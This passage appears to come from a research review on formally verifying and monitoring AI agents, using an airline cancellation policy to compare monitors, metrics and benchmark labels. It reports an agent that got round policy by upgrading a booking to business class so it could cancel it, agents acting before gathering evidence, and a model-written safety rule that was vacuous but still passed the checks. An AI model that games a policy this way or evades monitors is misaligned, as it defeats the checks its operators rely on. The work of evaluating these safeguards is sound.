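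Most servers use x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about an entire Linux program compiled for x86. As in the 123-library project, the proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs, whereas seL4's original proof did.

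### Verifying the agent framework

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes proving properties of the software around the model rather than of the model itself. This software, the agent framework, passes the model's chosen actions to the outside world. The proof allows the model to return any action of the permitted types at any step, so the result holds whether the model is competent, confused or under an attacker's control.

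They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework with four types of action, and proved three properties in Dafny. The agent can read files only inside its workspace, can call only tools on an approved list, and can't exceed a fixed number of steps. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every outside effect available to the agent goes through the verified software.
- The formal policy expresses what the owner wants.
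- The formal description of actions and effects matches what happens when the program runs.
- The unverified code that turns the model's text into typed actions works correctly.
- Dafny's verifier and compiler work correctly.

The first assumption is essentially FORGE's complete mediation. It excludes direct access to the network, faults in Python or the operating system, and hardware errors, so Moon and Varshney recommend also running the agent in a sandbox. They argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. That holds for actions that go through the verified software, but a more capable model may be better at finding a way around it.

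AI models also wrote the specifications and proofs, and one test exposed a weakness. The pipeline's fixed template for safety rules had no field for the sensitive actions of a document-search agent. When the model could read the agent's code while writing the safety property, it left the nearest field empty, which made the safety rule vacuous. The specification still passed three automatic quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. When the model had to write the property without seeing the code, the pipeline substituted an existing field, and the rule did constrain the agent. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each safety rule applies to something the agent can do.

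The three PocketFlow properties would not stop an ineligible cancellation, because an airline's approved list would have to include the cancel tool. If the airline added the cancellation formula to the verified policy, the proof would show that no cancel call gets through unless the six predicates permit it, whatever the model proposes. But the proof would assume that the database's five values and the judge's answer about Mia's chickenpox are correct.

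## Measuring whether the division works

To find out how many of the airline's customers get the right outcome, somebody has to run the agent on realistic requests and compare the results with the written policy, because a proof about the cancel call doesn't show this. An assessor who receives only a success rate should ask for the rest of this table.

| Ask for | How to work it out | What a good figure can hide |
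|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Written requirements with a formal rule, divided by all requirements in scope | Rules that mistranslate the policy |
| Violations | Count breaches of the encoded rules and of the written policy separately | Rules that no test came close to breaking |
| Wrong blocks | Permitted calls that the check stopped, divided by all permitted calls | Agents that stopped proposing such calls |
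| Safe success rate | Runs completed correctly and without a violation, divided by all runs | How serious the failures were |
| Recovery | Safe successes among the runs with a block | Blocks that should never have happened |
| Cost | Money, delay and staff time per request, plus the upkeep of the rules | Customers who gave up waiting |
| New tasks | The same figures on tasks that nobody used while writing the rules | New tasks that closely resemble the old ones |

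A monitor's success at stopping attacks means little unless the test also measures how much legitimate work it blocks. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor whose rules are written in Lean. The monitor cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The test session gave the agent no permission to change anything, so the monitor stopped legitimate changes along with malicious ones.

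Recovery rates also need careful reading. Sah and colleagues count any correct end state after an intervention as a recovery, even if the agent broke a rule to reach it. They also count ordinary tool errors as interventions.

### Safe success in ten runs

The safe success rate is

```
safe_success_rate = (1/n) × sum of completed × (1 − violation)
```

where *n* is the number of runs, `completed` is 1 if the run ended with the correct outcome, and `violation` is 1 if the agent broke any rule along the way. The ten runs below are hypothetical. The encoded rules accept a customer's "yes" from anywhere in the conversation, while the written policy requires a "yes" to the cancellation itself.

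| Runs | What happened | Completed | Broke an encoded rule | Broke the written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent cancelled an eligible booking after an explicit yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | The agent refused an ineligible request and explained why | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | The agent cancelled an eligible booking without asking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | The agent cancelled an eligible booking, but the customer had only said yes to an extra bag | Yes | No | Yes |
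| 1 | The agent cancelled an ineligible booking | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | An eligible customer gave up after repeated questions | No | No | No |

The agent completed 7 of the 10 runs, and 8 of the 10 conformed to the encoded rules. Its safe success rate is 60% by the encoded rules and 50% by the written policy. The completion and conformance rates alone don't determine either figure. With 70% completion and 80% conformance, safe success could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how many violations happened in completed runs.

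Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested three agents and found that those that finished a task had often also looked at data they didn't need or sent it to the wrong person (Singapore AISI, 2026). Checking error logs won't catch most failures either. In *τ²-bench*'s airline domain, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of a low-cost agent's failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool error.

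### What "zero violations" can mean

If a monitor blocks every call that breaks an encoded rule, scoring the runs against the same rules will always find zero violations. This confirms that the monitor works, but not that the rules express the policy. Soteria's 100% conformance is a result of this kind.

Sankar and colleagues supplement the built-in measure with a model judge that reads τ²-bench runs against the written policy. With their monitor, no call that the Lean rules forbid took effect, but the judge still flagged 5.6% of runs, or 6.5% when the monitor explained its refusals. Without a monitor, it flagged 9.7%. The judge was also one of the five agents under test, so it graded some of its own runs, and it could overlook evidence that the monitor had checked. Some of its flags are probably wrong, and it may have missed other violations.

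The encoded rules can also be stricter than the policy. Of the 1,702 calls the Lean monitor stopped, 164 broke no rules except two that go beyond the written policy. Sankar and colleagues count these calls separately, and any supplier of a monitor should do the same.

Because He and colleagues revised Soteria's rules while auditing its results, the same tasks can no longer test those rules independently. A supplier should finalize the rules before running new tasks. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also recommends scenarios written by independent authors and mutation tests, in which somebody deliberately breaks a rule to see whether any test fails.

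An agent may also have had no chance to break a rule. In one *PROBE* conversation, a simulated customer kept asking to book for eight passengers, but the agent never called the booking tool, so the check on the passenger limit had nothing to examine. Each count of violations should therefore come with the number of times the agent could have broken the rule.

Suppose an independent auditor read one run of each of Soteria's 207 tasks against the written policy and found no violation. If the true violation rate were *r* and the runs were independent, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *r*)^207. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 1.4%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the audit couldn't rule out a violation rate of up to 1.4%. Only 50 of the tasks concern the airline, and for those alone the upper bound is 5.8%. Running the same tasks with more models would add less evidence than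 running new tasks.

When violations are rare, checking a rule against known violations takes fewer tests than checking it against random requests. The formal rule in the worked example lets through 2 violations in 10,000 requests. To show that the rate is no higher than that, an auditor would need about 15,000 random requests with no violation let through. To show that the rule misses no more than 0.5% of violations, the auditor would need about 600 known violations, all of them blocked.

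### Where the reference labels come from

Every figure in the first table depends on labels for the right answer. These can come from people or automated methods, and each source misses different kinds of errors.

| Source of the label | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Final state of the database | How the agent got there, and what it told the customer |
| Program that audits the trace | Anything its rules leave out or mistranslate |
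| People | Details in long traces, and cases where the policy is unclear |
| Panel of models | Errors that the models share |

Database labels often pass a run in which the agent skipped a required step. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in runs that passed, an unguarded agent made 25.4% of its airline changes and 47.6% of its retail changes without first doing a lookup that the policy required. A run can also pass when the agent fails and leaves the database unchanged. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes a run that passed even though the customer asked to return two orders and the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool.

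The answer key can be wrong. According to Princeton HAL, some keys in the original airline set require cancellations that the policy forbids. A gate that correctly refused such a cancellation would make the agent fail the task.

Other cases are open to dispute. In one run that He and colleagues describe, an agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the run got full credit on the benchmark. The benchmark compares the whole database with its answer key, so the key must include the upgrade. The airline would have to decide whether its policy permits the workaround before anyone could label the run.

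An auditing program avoids some of these problems because it reads the steps, but if it uses the same rules as the monitor, it makes the same mistakes. Sah and colleagues compared their audit script's labels with those of a language model that was also one of their two agents. The panel of models used for FormalJudge's labels also included the judge under test.

People remain the best reference for the written policy, provided that they label the runs independently and someone reports how often they agree. Their labels can also show how far to trust automated ones. *OpenComputer* (2026) had people assess 120 finished computer tasks, then compared their verdicts with those of a hard-coded verifier and a model judge that used the same checklist. The verifier matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of the individual checklist items, but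 one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. The judge also worked from screenshots, while the verifier could inspect the application's data, so the gap may be due as much to the evidence as to the method.

### Was the evidence there before the action?

An agent can issue the right refund by luck. Suppose it has to refund a duplicate charge but looks up a different charge for the same amount. The refund may go through correctly, although nothing the agent had seen supported it.

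*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) introduces SafeActBench to detect such cases, with 656 test cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. A ledger records each fact the agent has established, where the fact came from and which record it describes. For each action, a deterministic program checks that the required facts were in the ledger before the agent acted. It also checks the tool, target and arguments, and whether later actions use the real results of earlier ones. In some test cases, the right outcome is not to act, but the agent must still investigate first.

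The three highest overall scores were 67.2% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, 66.0% for Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code and 65.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Claude Opus 5 was right 97.7% of the time when it only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, but scored 60.3% when it had to find the evidence and take a single action itself.

The agents mostly had difficulty finishing the investigation before acting. Across ten combinations of model and agent software, in 37% to 67% of the single-action runs where the agent tried to act, it did so before the investigation was complete. When the agent finished investigating first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. In a separate test of three combinations, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable, and the agents still acted in about half of the runs.

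The scoring program seems reliable. Reviewers checked 300 of its verdicts on whether the evidence supported an action and disagreed with five. Deciding what counts as established is harder. Two annotators agreed on 95.8% of actions overall but on only 86.7% of individual requirements. The score shows what evidence the agent had seen but doesn't show whether the agent relied on it.

A low score matters less where software gathers the evidence itself. If the airline's cancel tool computes the booking's age from the database, an agent that skips the lookup can't cause a late cancellation. The score matters more for facts that no tool checks, such as whether the agent read the customer's second message before it reported the reason for cancelling.

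### How strong the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues systematically reviewed research on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. They searched six databases in May 2026 and found 71 distinct records. They excluded 24 after reading titles and abstracts and another 9 after reading the full texts, which left 38 studies.

They then graded the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a method from medicine with four levels of certainty. Each claim started at High and dropped one level for each of these problems that applied: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, a narrow setting, and too little data. Seven claims ended at Very Low and two at Moderate. The Moderate claims are that no agent scored above 60% on one broad safety benchmark, and that models write temporal logic with valid syntax more than 90% of the time. Neither shows that a particular way of dividing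 the work is effective.

Even these grades may be too high. GRADE normally starts observational evidence at Low. Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that standard to lower each grade by one level, but Low is two levels below High. Starting at Low would put all nine claims at Very Low.

Some of the claims also need rewording. One is that enforcement reduces the safe success rate, but its source, the verifier tax study, doesn't show this. Another is that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance, a result that is largely guaranteed by design.

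One reviewer chose the studies. In September 2026, three of the review's authors repeated the search and screened 37 records by title and abstract. They largely agreed, but they found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, 10 of which were already available during the original search. All three also judged three of the included studies off topic. The repeated search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies, so it was a better test of how consistently people apply the criteria than of whether the original search was complete.

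Dantas and colleagues also propose a way to choose between systems. The buyer sets a minimum share of requirements that the rules must be able to express and a maximum delay, then picks the system with the highest safe success rate. None of the 38 studies reports all three figures consistently on the same tasks.

### Comparing a check and a judge on the same steps

Researchers rarely have a formal check and a judge decide on the same proposed calls from the same evidence and then score both against independent labels. Several studies come close to this comparison. Yu and colleagues ran a model verifier in the same test setup as their gate. The verifier needed 347 model calls in 250 simulated conversations and refused 173 proposals, while the gate took about 3 microseconds per decision and needed no model calls. The gate therefore uses less compute, but comparing their accuracy would require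 a correct label for each proposal.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) compares a fast permission gate with a model judge, using the same policy and tools for both. Neither let through a violation that the study's checker could detect. In 64 ordinary tasks, the gate refused 25 proposed actions and completed 51 tasks, while the judge refused 3 actions and completed 57 tasks. This comparison has the same difficulty, because an ordinary task can contain a mistaken action, and without a label for each action nobody can tell how many of the 25 refusals were wrong.

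An airline could run the missing comparison on its cancellation rule:

1. Record proposed cancel calls from runs without a guard, and save the conversation and database as they stood before each call.
2. Have two policy officers, who have not seen the formula, label each call as permitted, forbidden or unclear. A third person settles disagreements.
3. Give the formal check and the judge the same saved records. If the rule needs `reason_covered`, give both the same answer for it.
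4. Count the violations that each one misses and the permitted calls that each one blocks, and list the calls on which they disagree.
5. Report the unclear calls separately, because they show where the policy needs rewriting.

The sample needs many violations. At the error rates in the worked example, the judge would miss two or three of 50 violations and the formal rule probably none, which is too small a difference to rule out chance. With 400 violations, the judge would be expected to miss 20 and the formal rule 2. Only 4% of ordinary requests are violations, so the airline should collect extra violations and then weight the results to match its normal mix of requests.

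Saved calls can't show what an agent does after a refusal. To measure that, the airline has to run whole tasks several times with no guard, with the formal check, with the judge and with both. The check and the judge should give equally informative refusal messages. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents recovered 48 blocked actions when the monitor explained its refusals and 34 when it didn't, so a check with better messages could score higher for that reason alone. The test should also use the airline's real tools, because *Reason Less, Verify More* found that gates helped where the tools allowed forbidden changes but added little where the tools already enforced their own rules.
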